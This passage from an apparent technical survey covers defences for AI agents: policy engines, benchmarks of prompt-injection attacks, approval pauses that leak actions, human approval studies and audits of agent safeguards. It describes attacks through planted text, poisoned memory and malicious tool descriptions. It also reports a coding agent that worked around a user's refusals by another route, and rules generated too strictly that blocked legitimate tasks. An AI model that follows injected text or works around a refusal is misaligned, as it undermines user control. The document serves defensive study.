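The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*. They describe each tool by a list of facts, such as whether it reads credentials, contacts the network or changes remote records. They then apply the same policy to the same facts in three forms: rules in a logic language, ordinary Python code with scores and conditions (which they call heuristics), and a prompt to the model gpt-oss-120b. One of their sample logic rules denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network:

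```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

Twelve of the test's 20 scenarios involved a single call, and eight involved a sequence of calls, such as reading customer records from a database and then updating a project on GitHub. Each of these calls may be harmless alone, but together they send the records outside. All three forms classified all 20 scenarios correctly, so they stopped every violation and blocked no legitimate work.

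Ravindran and Deochake then removed parts of the policy but kept the facts. Without the explicit rules and the table of risky combinations, the model got 15 of 20 scenarios right. The reported scores imply that 14 scenarios should be blocked and 6 allowed, so a check that refused everything would have scored 14. The model wrongly refused 4 of the 6 legitimate scenarios and allowed 1 violation. Without its rules on sequences, the Python version's score also dropped, to 16, and all 4 of its errors were forbidden sequences that it allowed.

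The completeness of the rules evidently mattered more in this test than their form. But the model required more computation, using about 2,700 input tokens for each decision, while the logic solver's running time was negligible.

Ravindran and Deochake caution that the score of 20 out of 20 comes from a small set of scenarios, which they designed alongside the rules. The perfect score shows that all three versions implement the intended policy, but not that the policy would cover the calls made in a real deployment.

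They also used the three forms to decide which of 16 third-party tools to admit. Eight were harmless and eight had hidden malicious behaviour. With evidence from descriptions, system calls and trial runs, each form rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding source code analysis made the results worse. The Python version rejected all eight malicious tools but also five harmless ones, and the other two forms each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. The analysis had found powerful functions in harmless administrative tools, and the rules treated such functions as a sign of danger.

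### Rules that a model writes

Writing rules by hand for every task a user might request is impractical, so some systems have a model write them. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compile each user's request into a set of permissions before the agent reads any outside material, much as TraceGrant does with its Contracts. For the request "pay $100 to BillPay", the permission looks roughly like this:

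```
tool:       send_money   (effect: financial)
recipient:  BillPay      (must match the user's request)
amount:     100          (must match the user's request)
uses:       1
```

For other requests, an argument may have to come from the output of a particular tool, such as the one that reads the bill. Arguments that don't affect security can take any value. ToolFence uses ordinary code to check every call against the permissions. If the agent proposes a step that no permission covers, an isolated model judge reviews it and can add a permission, and the agent then has to propose the call again.

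GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly old and small model, wrote the permissions and acted as the judge. With Qwen3-max as the agent, the results on four benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attacks that succeeded, without and with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | planted text | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | planted text, poisoned memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
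| MCPTox | malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

Li and colleagues also compared ToolFence with a judge that reviews every call, using ASB with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. Attacks succeeded in 45.4 per cent of runs without a defence, 7.0 per cent with the judge and 5.1 per cent with ToolFence. While under attack, the agent completed 42.0 per cent of its tasks with the judge and 44.3 per cent with ToolFence. The difference in protection was small, but the agent took 3.6 times as long with the judge as it did without a defence, and 1.8 times as long with ToolFence. When the researchers removed only ToolFence's checks on arguments, the attack rate rose to 24.0 per cent. Without those checks, an attacker can still change an argument such as the recipient, even if the agent is restricted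 to the right tools.

Generated rules can be too loose or too strict. To find out how often the permissions were too loose, Li and colleagues labelled 285 proposed calls as unauthorised and 227 as legitimate. ToolFence allowed 5 of the unauthorised calls and refused none of the legitimate ones. All 5 came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from cannot catch this, because the value did come from the user.

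The rate of 1.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly confirms that ToolFence's checks work as designed. To the calls that an agent had actually proposed, the researchers added two kinds of violation: using a permission at the wrong stage of a task, and reusing one after its budget had run out. ToolFence has a check for each, and those two checks account for 226 of the 280 calls it blocked.

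Overly tight permissions were more common. Without the review of missing permissions, the agent completed 35.8 per cent of its tasks on ASB, compared with 44.3 per cent with the review and 40.1 per cent with no defence at all. The model that compiled the request had apparently left out a necessary step in about a fifth of the tasks that the full system could complete.

The review corrects those omissions, but attackers can also exploit it. AgentLAB spreads each attack over several records so that a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the job. Li and colleagues found that the judge sometimes approved overly broad permissions in such cases, which may partly explain why 29.4 per cent of AgentLAB attacks still succeeded.

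ActGov's rules also erred mainly by refusing too much. In a separate experiment on AgentDyn, models wrote the rules without human review, from half as much material and in five rounds instead of ten. At most 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, as before. But the agent completed only 28 to 53 per cent of ordinary tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules, compared with 60 per cent under the reviewed rules. The lack of human review probably explains some of the difference, but the researchers changed too many things at once to tell how much.

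Blocked customers will complain about errors of this kind, and the danger is that developers respond by loosening the rules until the complaints stop.

Both systems generate rules from tasks and tool descriptions, so neither provides an error rate for turning a company's written refund policy into code. AutoCedar, by Vatsa and colleagues (2026), is part of the research on translating ordinary-language requirements into access rules, and it uses a verifier to guide the model. A verifier can catch contradictory rules, but it can't determine what an ambiguous policy means, such as when the shop's 30 days begin.

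Jing and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they rewrote their 50 scenarios as formal rules to check their labels. The rules reproduced the specialists' answer in 198 of 200 cases. In the other two, the policy was unclear about who had to issue an approval. The specialists had read it as permitting the operation, while a stricter reading left the question open. The 198 matches don't measure how reliably policies can be translated into rules, because the researchers already had the answers when they wrote the rules. The two exceptions are more informative because someone has to choose a reading, and a model that writes the rule may choose one without flagging it. This is a good reason to store the policy sentence next to each rule, as *NOMOS* does, so that a reviewer can spot the choice.

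### When the researchers write both the rules and the tests

If the same people write a rule and its tests, any case they didn't think of will be missing from both, so the rule can pass every test and still fail when that case occurs. ToolGuardian's 20 scenarios have this weakness, and so do the violations that ToolFence's designers added to their own data.

Rules perform worse on cases they weren't developed for. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues applied the rules they had developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, the agent completed 10 per cent of the ordinary tasks, down from 60 per cent with rules developed for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5 to 22.4 per cent. No attack succeeded in either test, but attacks are easier to stop when the rules permit so little. Until a company adapts the rules to its own tools and customers, its results will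 probably be closer to these than to those on the benchmark the rules were developed for.

Comparing percentages across papers is also risky. On AgentDojo, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 3 to 7 per cent of the time in the ActGov paper, and 16 and 21 per cent for two models in the ToolFence paper. The papers use different models and probably different attack texts. CaMeL, an older defence that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed 18 to 31 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks in one paper and 37 and 43 per cent in the other. On AgentDyn it completed none, possibly because it can't handle such tasks or because the researchers' adaptation of it didn't work.

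The attackers in these tests also adapt little to the defences they face. ToolFence averages its AgentDojo results over six standard ways of wording an attack. AgentLAB refined its attacks in advance and then froze them. A real attacker who finds that a planted account number doesn't work can study the refusal and try something else. Anderson's point about tiger teams therefore applies even to a success rate of 0.0 per cent.

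Benchmarks contain a much higher share of forbidden requests than a shop would receive, so they understate how much wrongly blocked work matters. If 10 of every 10,000 refund requests were forbidden, and the judges made errors at the same rates as in the OpenFGA and Cedar tests, Qwen3.5-27B would let through about one forbidden refund in every 450,000 requests and refuse nearly 6,000 legitimate ones. Safeguard would refuse more than 100,000 legitimate requests out of the same 450,000. A coded check on who bought the order would make neither mistake, as long as the order record is correct and the developer wrote the comparison properly.

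The shop's own error rates may be quite different. A few weeks of logging without enforcement, as in AgentCore's trial mode, would show how many legitimate refunds a check would refuse. It wouldn't show much about violations, because few or none may occur in that time.

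## Approval steps tested on frameworks and on people

A shop may not want to leave some refund judgements to a coded rule or a model, such as whether a photo really shows a broken lamp. That is one reason to send refunds above $40 to a member of staff. The software must then hold the refund until she decides, and she must notice when a request is wrong. Studies from 2026 found weaknesses in both the software and the people.

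### How a run pauses and resumes

Suppose the agent proposes a $45 refund for the lamp on order 5120. An approval step works roughly like this:

1. The guard answers "ask", and the framework stops before it calls the refund function.
2. The framework saves the state of the run: the conversation so far, the pending call and the point the workflow had reached. If the state is in a database, the program can shut down while it waits.
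3. The application shows the request to a member of staff, who may answer in ten seconds or the next morning.
4. The application loads the saved state and adds her answer. If she approved, the refund function runs. If she refused, the model receives a message to that effect and continues from there.

Frameworks differ in where they pick up again. LangGraph, which represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, restarts the interrupted step from its first line. Take this step:

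```
def handle_claim(claim):
    email_customer("We are reviewing your claim.")
    answer = interrupt("Refund $45 on order 5120?")
    if answer == "approve":
        issue_refund(claim.order_id, 4500)
```

If a step emails a customer and then pauses for approval from a member of staff, LangGraph runs the whole step again when they answer, and the customer gets the email twice. Moving the email into an earlier step avoids this. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework store the results of completed work with the saved state, so they don't repeat it.

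### Four guarantees

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what an operator would expect from controls that pause or stop an agent:

- While the run waits for a decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- No action takes effect twice because the run resumed.
- Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

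An action takes effect when the tool can no longer undo it, for example when it sends the request that pays the customer. The action has not taken effect while the tool is still calculating the amount.

Khan infers these guarantees from the names of the controls and the documentation; the frameworks don't formally promise them. For example, a reader could easily take the phrase "pause graph execution" in LangGraph's documentation to mean that the whole graph pauses.

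### Probes of six frameworks

To test the guarantees, Khan wrote small programs that call no language model. Each one replaces the tools with functions that add a line to a log, so the log shows exactly when an action took effect and how often. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation. These were the results:

| Framework | Parallel action runs during the pause | Earlier action repeats on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
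|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes, for blocking tools | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, for blocking tools | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, for blocking tools | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, for blocking tools | no |
| CrewAI | has no approval before execution | not tested | yes, for blocking tools | lands first, then the timeout appears |

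A parallel action ran during the approval pause in all five frameworks that offer approval before execution. The five include both LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, so they represent four separate designs. CrewAI is not among them because it asks for human feedback only after the tool has run.

The first failure could happen in the shop if the model proposes two calls in the same turn, the $45 refund and an email telling the customer her money is on its way. The refund needs approval and the email doesn't, so the framework holds the refund but sends the email. The member of staff then refuses a refund that the customer already expects. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the framework sends the email before it shows the member of staff the request.

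Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions placed behind the approval.

The cancellation failures happen because a blocking tool runs on a separate thread, which Python can't interrupt. If an operator cancels the run, the program stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread carries on and may still issue the refund. Python tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly wherever Khan tested them. The OpenAI SDK avoids a similar problem with timeouts because it doesn't allow them on tools it can't stop.

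Some developers use a workflow engine such as Temporal, which records each completed action and doesn't repeat it after a restart. In Khan's tests, Temporal prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation.

### How often models trigger the problem

An action can run during a pause only if the workflow or the model puts it in parallel with another action. Khan gave four models three tasks, 100 times each, and passed their proposals to a real LangGraph workflow. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. These rates are higher than for a random selection of tasks, because the three tasks had already led models to propose parallel calls in an earlier test of ten.

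Whenever a model proposed the risky call alongside a harmless one, the risky action went through, because Khan built the workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on a parallel branch that had no approval step. The 215 runs therefore show how often these models propose parallel calls on tasks that encourage them. They don't show that LangGraph would pay a refund whose own step is waiting for approval, and the random workflows suggest that it wouldn't.

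Models behaved differently on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines that Khan didn't write. Across 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 of those turns, a model proposed an action that would need approval, never alongside a lookup. Claude always proposed one change per turn, while GPT-4o proposed two or more in 9 of its 52 such turns. The benchmark's software runs only the first call in each turn, so the models' history contained only single calls, which may have encouraged them to make changes one at a time.

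How often a model proposes changes together seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan chose five jobs that each consist of two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o proposed both changes together in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and writing to tell her is the same kind of job. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a developer should count parallel calls in the application's own logs rather than rely on these rates.

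### A gate outside the framework

Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask for permission just before it acts. The tool's wrapper sends an identifier for the run, a key for the action and a flag that shows whether the action needs approval. The gate then decides roughly as follows:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run was cancelled:              refuse
    if (run, key) was released before: refuse as a duplicate
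    if (run, key) was rejected before: refuse
    if needs_approval:                 hold until someone decides
    otherwise:                         release
```

If LangGraph repeats a step on resuming, the second request for the same action has the same key, and the gate blocks it. The gate also blocks requests from a thread that keeps running after its run is cancelled. The developer has to choose keys carefully. One of Khan's examples builds the key from the order number, but within a single run this would block a legitimate refund for the bowl after one for the lamp. The shop's claim-based key avoids this problem.

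In a repeat of the 1,200 live runs, this time with SoundGate, no action took effect without approval. The comparison favours the gate, though, because Khan marked the risky action itself as needing approval in the SoundGate runs, while the plain LangGraph workflow had the approval on a neighbouring branch. SoundGate doesn't pause the whole run while the refund waits for approval, so it still releases the email unless the developer has marked that as needing approval too.

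The gate's logic is short, and Khan checked it more thoroughly than is usual. Khan used proof tools to show that a mathematical model of the gate obeys the safety rules, and a model checker explored about 75 million of the model's possible states without finding a violation. Khan then ran 12 million random operations through both the model and the real program, and the results always matched. During development, random testing revealed that a tool could get a held action released by resubmitting it without the approval flag. Model checking revealed that the gate recorded a late rejection for an action it had already released. Khan fixed both faults. The proofs cover the model rather than the program, and they assume that the operating system and the standard code libraries work.

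They also assume that every side effect passes through the gate. This is complete mediation again, and it's the hardest condition to meet in a large codebase. The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, but a tool without it bypasses the gate without warning. Khan's remedy is to have Linux block the tool's process from contacting anything except the gate, so that a forgotten wrapper causes an error. A tool confined like this couldn't contact the payment company either, so for real refunds a trusted service would have to make the payment after the release, much like the refund service that alone holds the payment key.

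Khan ran 20 tau-bench conversations with the gate to see whether it interferes with ordinary work. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted, typically delaying each by about a millisecond. But every change in the test was approved immediately, so the results don't show how an agent or a customer copes with a wait of several hours.

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, Khan, who also wrote the gate it evaluates. The findings about the frameworks are easier to trust than the comparison with the gate, because the probes are short and other people can rerun them. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Most concern repeated work or confusion between several pending approvals. None describes an action that ran while an approval was pending, though an operator might not notice if this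 happened.

According to Khan, the maintainers have fixed some of this. In January 2026, LangGraph's developers closed three bugs with parallel approvals and accepted a partial fix for single approvals. Their own request for a general solution remains open. Khan also reported that a crash at certain moments could make LangGraph repeat a completed action. Other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed fixes were awaiting a decision.

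A developer can prevent most of these failures without a new component. The approval should come directly before the action it protects, in the same branch. The harness can run calls with side effects one at a time, which is somewhat slower but removes the parallel case. The shop's claim-based key already prevents a second payment when a step repeats. After a cancellation, the application should look up the refund at the payment company before it reports that nothing happened. It's also worth repeating Khan's probes on the shop's own workflow, with a log in place of the payment function.

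### What people approve

Even if the software correctly holds every action for approval, the person reviewing them may approve the wrong ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

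Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed each action first and either allowed it or passed it to the participant. Participants in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
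|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between them and the group with model review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

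Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules alone rarely determined whether an action went ahead. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Both private-information actions in the simulated day were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything participants had requested. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for such actions, perhaps because they couldn't know what would happen during the day.

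It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get requests in it, so the remaining requests went to more permissive people. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of all unrequested actions in this group went ahead, including those decided by a rule, against 40 per cent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan also added participants to this group later, which broke the random assignment, but the first 94 participants showed a similar pattern.

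The group with model review may be the most informative for developers. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participant, along with only three that the tasks required. Participants should therefore have refused most of the few requests they saw, but they approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Filtering out routine requests evidently isn't enough if the remaining ones look just as routine.

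Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. No real money or data was at stake, and a traveller may welcome an offer to call the airport, which most people in every group accepted. Participants' contradictions are a better sign of error. In 56 cases, someone in the group with rules was asked to approve an action they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a shop can't find out how well its approval step works by asking staff whether they feel in charge.

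### What experienced users say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle requests from coding agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These are people's own accounts, and the sample came partly from professional contacts and online forums, so the real level of attention could well be lower.

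About three quarters of respondents look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access, but 62 per cent would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent would never give an agent full administrator rights. If the answer will always be no, the developer should write the refusal as a rule, so that a tired person doesn't eventually approve the request.

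One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and refused several requests. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it still respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that users often want the agent to find another route. But clicking the button rejects only one action, and the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

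They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may trust the agent, or may be tired and behind schedule. If the shop's staff approve nearly every refund between $40 and $60, somebody should check whether a sample of those refunds was right before raising the threshold.

### Between constant requests and hidden review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 research proposals and, in May and June 2026, five commercial agents for general users from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that the commercial agents mostly either ask the user for approval very often or let a model decide in ways the user can't see or control.

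ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without requesting approval. When the researchers set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without requesting it. The browser's record of the call marked approval as not required. Codex makes automatic review more visible, as a separate setting that is off by default. But the setting covers every tool in a session, so a user can't keep manual approval only for payments.

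These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could observe them only from outside. The 21 research proposals don't solve the problem either, because none combines little effort for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

A developer who writes guard code for one application has an advantage over the makers of a general assistant, because the developer can know the rules that apply. A shop, for example, can put its refund rules into code that anyone can inspect. The code can then decide most requests, and staff need to review only the rest.

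### What to send for approval and what to show

A request that passes the automatic checks should still go to staff if the outcome depends on a judgement and a mistake would be costly or hard to undo. For the lamp, staff have to judge whether the photo and the customer's account are convincing.

Small changes the shop can easily reverse can usually go ahead with a log entry. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown could suit an internal note on an order, but probably not a refund to a bank card, since the shop may not get the money back.

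The request itself could look like this:

```
Refund $45.00 to customer 881 for the lamp on order 5120

Why you are seeing this:  the refund is above $40
Please judge:             does the photo show the damage described?
Evidence:                 customer's photo and message; assessment: $45.00
Already refunded:         $30.00 for the vase
Can this be undone?       not without the customer's cooperation
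Also waiting:             email telling the customer about the refund

[Approve this refund]  [Refuse this request]  [Refuse any payment for the lamp]
```

The guard should fill in the amounts and the order from the database, not from the model's summary. Naming the question gives the staff member something to decide beyond "allow" or "deny". The line about undoing the refund follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues, who found that people weigh whether they can reverse an action. The list of waiting actions deals with the parallel email, provided the harness holds that email back.

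The last two buttons let the member of staff refuse either one call or the whole approach. If they choose the third, the guard has to record that decision against the claim and apply it to every tool that can give the customer money or store credit.

An approval step also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Khan adds a timer that rejects a held action after a set period, and a late approval has no effect. The shop could reject the action after a day and pass the customer to a person, so that her claim doesn't get lost in a queue.

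None of these studies compared different versions of a request, so we don't know whether this layout would lead to better decisions. Yan's participants all saw equally detailed descriptions, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many unrequested actions. The shop could test its own version by giving staff old claims with known answers, including some they should refuse, and counting how many they approve.

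## What public repositories show about the checks developers write

A developer could build everything in the refund example, from the ownership check to the approval screen. Several researchers have read agent code and configuration files on GitHub to find out what developers actually build. Most of the projects are general tools such as coding assistants, so the results are more about commands and files than about refunds.

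### Controls in 157 agent projects

Researchers at York University and Polytechnique Montréal carried out the broadest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", and added projects from curated lists and related repositories. A rerun of the searches in May 2026 returned 5,852 hits, many of them duplicate or unsuitable. The researchers kept projects with at least 100 stars that use a language model, contain a runnable program or package, and let the model take at least one kind of action. Of the 157 projects that remained, 72 write or maintain software, and only 14 serve a particular field.

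Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, configuration and tests. They recorded where the agent can act, which safeguards and tests exist, and how outside text or the agent's own behaviour might reach something sensitive. They had to base every label on something in the repository. The labels show which controls are present but not whether they work. The researchers didn't measure how often two reviewers independently chose the same label, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

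For each item in the first column, the table shows the share of projects that have each kind of control, counting only projects whose agent can reach that item. A dash means the researchers give no figure.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandbox or isolation | Permission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the host computer | 148 | 92.6% | 69.6% | 66.2% |
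| Files | 153 | – | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Networks and outside services | 156 | 91.7% | – | 65.4% |
| Stored credentials | 155 | 91.6% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Plugins and tool servers | 144 | 93.8% | – | 68.1% |
| Browser sessions | 119 | 92.4% | – | 72.3% |

The approval category covers 92.6 per cent of projects, but it also includes authentication, so the figure is not the share of projects in which a person approves commands. The category includes both Gemini CLI, which asks the user to confirm actions, and Cherry Studio, which requires a token from programs that call its local interface.

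The percentages in each column also barely change from row to row. This suggests that the researchers recorded whether a project has a control anywhere, then counted it for everything the agent can reach. If so, the table can't show whether the control covers a particular route. For example, a project might require approval for a command sent from its chat window but run the same command without approval when it comes through the web interface.

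The researchers consider this kind of gap the main weakness. In 152 projects, several routes lead to similar powers, so a control on one may not cover the others. In 123 projects, an action checked in interactive use might be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. They say these situations need review but are not confirmed vulnerabilities. In one of the clearer cases, an unauthenticated web request could reach the host's command shell, and the reviewers found no sandbox. The developers could fix this by authenticating the caller, checking the command and running it in a sandbox.

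Of the projects whose agents could reach stored credentials, 36.1 per cent had no visible way to manage secrets or remove them from output. About 30 per cent of the projects with access to files or commands had no visible sandbox, and 26.9 per cent of those with browser access had no visible limit on websites or session data.

The researchers recommend defining each control by what it protects, so that the same rule applies to every route to it. The shop does this by putting the refund guard in the only service that holds the payment key.

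### Many tests, few hostile ones

Tests were common, but few of them imitated an attacker:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection and other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

A conventional test might confirm that the software saves a setting correctly. A security test checks a limit on what the agent can do or what data the model receives. For example, the tests for Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, check that it can't open a forbidden domain and that the software removes password fields from what the model receives. An adversarial test supplies hostile text and checks that the agent or its guard still prevents the forbidden action.

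The researchers identified 45 projects in which outside text could influence a later sensitive action, and 44 of them (97.8 per cent) lacked adversarial tests. The true number of such projects is probably higher, since 119 projects give the agent access to browser sessions and web pages are an obvious source of outside text.

Knowing that a test exists also gives little indication of which mistakes it would catch. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten large open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars. They looked mainly at harness code that depends on the model's output, and used mutation testing, in which software makes a small change to the code and checks whether any existing test then fails. In the refund guard, the software might change `amount_cents > remaining` to `amount_cents >= remaining`. The guard would then refuse a refund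 of exactly the remaining $50, and a test of that refund would catch the error by failing.

On average, the projects' tests caught 33.6 per cent of these artificial faults. The results ranged from 3.6 per cent for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 70.9 per cent for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Browser Use has sensible domain tests but scored 25.2 per cent. The faults were spread across all the code that handles model output, so this score doesn't mean that the domain checks are poorly tested.

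Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 conditions in this code, the points where the program chooses what to do next. Existing tests exercised every outcome for about a quarter of the conditions and never reached half of them. Conditions that apply a policy were tested most thoroughly, with every outcome exercised for 15 of 30, compared with 63 of 165 for conditions that handle the model's proposed tool calls.

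The researchers suggest that policy conditions did well because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny". Such a test checks whether the harness enforces the decision, but not whether the decision is right. For example, a stand-in would correctly return "deny" for order 5121 even if the real ownership check compared the wrong fields. Developers also need tests that run the real policy against known records.

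Kimi Code's developers have reusable tools for this kind of testing, including scripted fake models and simulated servers. The shop could also script a model to propose a refund on a neighbour's order, then run the real guard with a test database. Xiong and colleagues have a reason to stress the gaps in existing tests because they are promoting their own test generator, but they measured those tests with standard tools that others can use.

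### Security rules in 481 instruction files

Developers write many rules as instructions instead of code. Coding agents read these from files such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, a format that several products share. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of the two files in 26.3 per cent. In an estimated 77.8 per cent of the repositories with such a file, the instructions include at least one prohibition.

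In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan examined how many such rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. The study covers 481 public CLAUDE.md files from August 2026. A program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never", "must" or "only". Claude Sonnet 5 classed 870 of them as security rules and decided whether a built-in control could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers.

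The model found a matching control for 144 of the 870 rules, or 16.6 per cent. One of the two practitioners, using a loose standard, estimated the share at 14.3 per cent. Under a strict standard, after the two had settled their disagreements, the estimate was 4.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7). About a third of the model's matches met the strict standard.

On the loose standard, a control matches if it can target the command, path or domain in the rule. The strict standard requires the control to cover the whole rule, including any condition or approval, without blocking many safe actions as well. These examples show the difference:

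- *"Do not run rails credentials"*, which names one exact command, matches on both standards.
- *"Commit and push only when asked"* also passes the strict standard, because an ask rule can make Claude Code get the user's approval for those commands.
- *"Never commit secrets"* may pass on the loose standard, because a deny rule can target the commit command. It fails the strict one. The deny rule would block every commit, and no permission rule reads the contents of a commit to find a secret.
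- *"Never merge to main, only the user does that"* fails because the controls can't separate the forbidden case from the allowed one.

The strict figure is more useful to a developer who wants to replace a sentence with a setting, because a loose match means only that a setting exists for the same command.

The wording of a rule doesn't show whether a control exists for it. The model matched 23 per cent of rules containing "never" to a control, compared with 7 per cent of those containing "must", but the margins of error were wide and overlapped. A developer therefore has to check the product's documentation for each rule.

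The extraction program also missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full, mostly because those rules were plain statements or fragments. The sample leans towards new and little-known projects. In a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1 per cent of the rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand. In each collection, a minority of the rules had matches, but the exact share depends on the sample as well as the standard.

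### Which of the remaining rules code could check

For the 726 rules without a match, the model also recorded a reason:

| Reason | Rules | Share of all 870 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra code could check the rule | 446 | 51.3% |
| The rule needs open-ended judgement | 181 | 20.8% |
| The control lacks information it needs | 99 | 11.4% |

No person validated this split, and Yan warns against reading the 446 rules as the share of the gap that code could close. The split is also incomplete because most of the model's 144 matches failed the strict standard, which left roughly 90 rules without a reason they should have had.

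The categories are still a useful guide to where custom code might help. For "never commit secrets", Yan suggests a secret scanner or a hook that runs before each commit. Enforcing a ban on a risky function needs a program that checks the source code for it. Neither check would be perfect. For example, a scanner can recognise the standard format of an access key but may miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

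The control lacks the information to enforce 99 of the rules. These rules concern where data came from, whether somebody approved an action, or the state of another system. Code with access to the right records, like the refund guard, might enforce some of them.

Code is less useful for the 181 rules that need judgement, unless the developer replaces them with narrower rules that it can test.

Rules about authorisation and approval formed the largest group, 290 of the 870, and the model found a match for only 6.9 per cent of them, compared with 31.5 per cent of rules about destructive commands. The exact figures are uncertain because the model's grouping of the rules often differed from a practitioner's. The difference is still plausible, since a deny rule can name a dangerous command.

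Yan didn't check whether the projects enforced their rules in other ways, such as hooks or automatic checks on submitted code, so a rule without a built-in match may still be enforced.

### Copied and neglected rules

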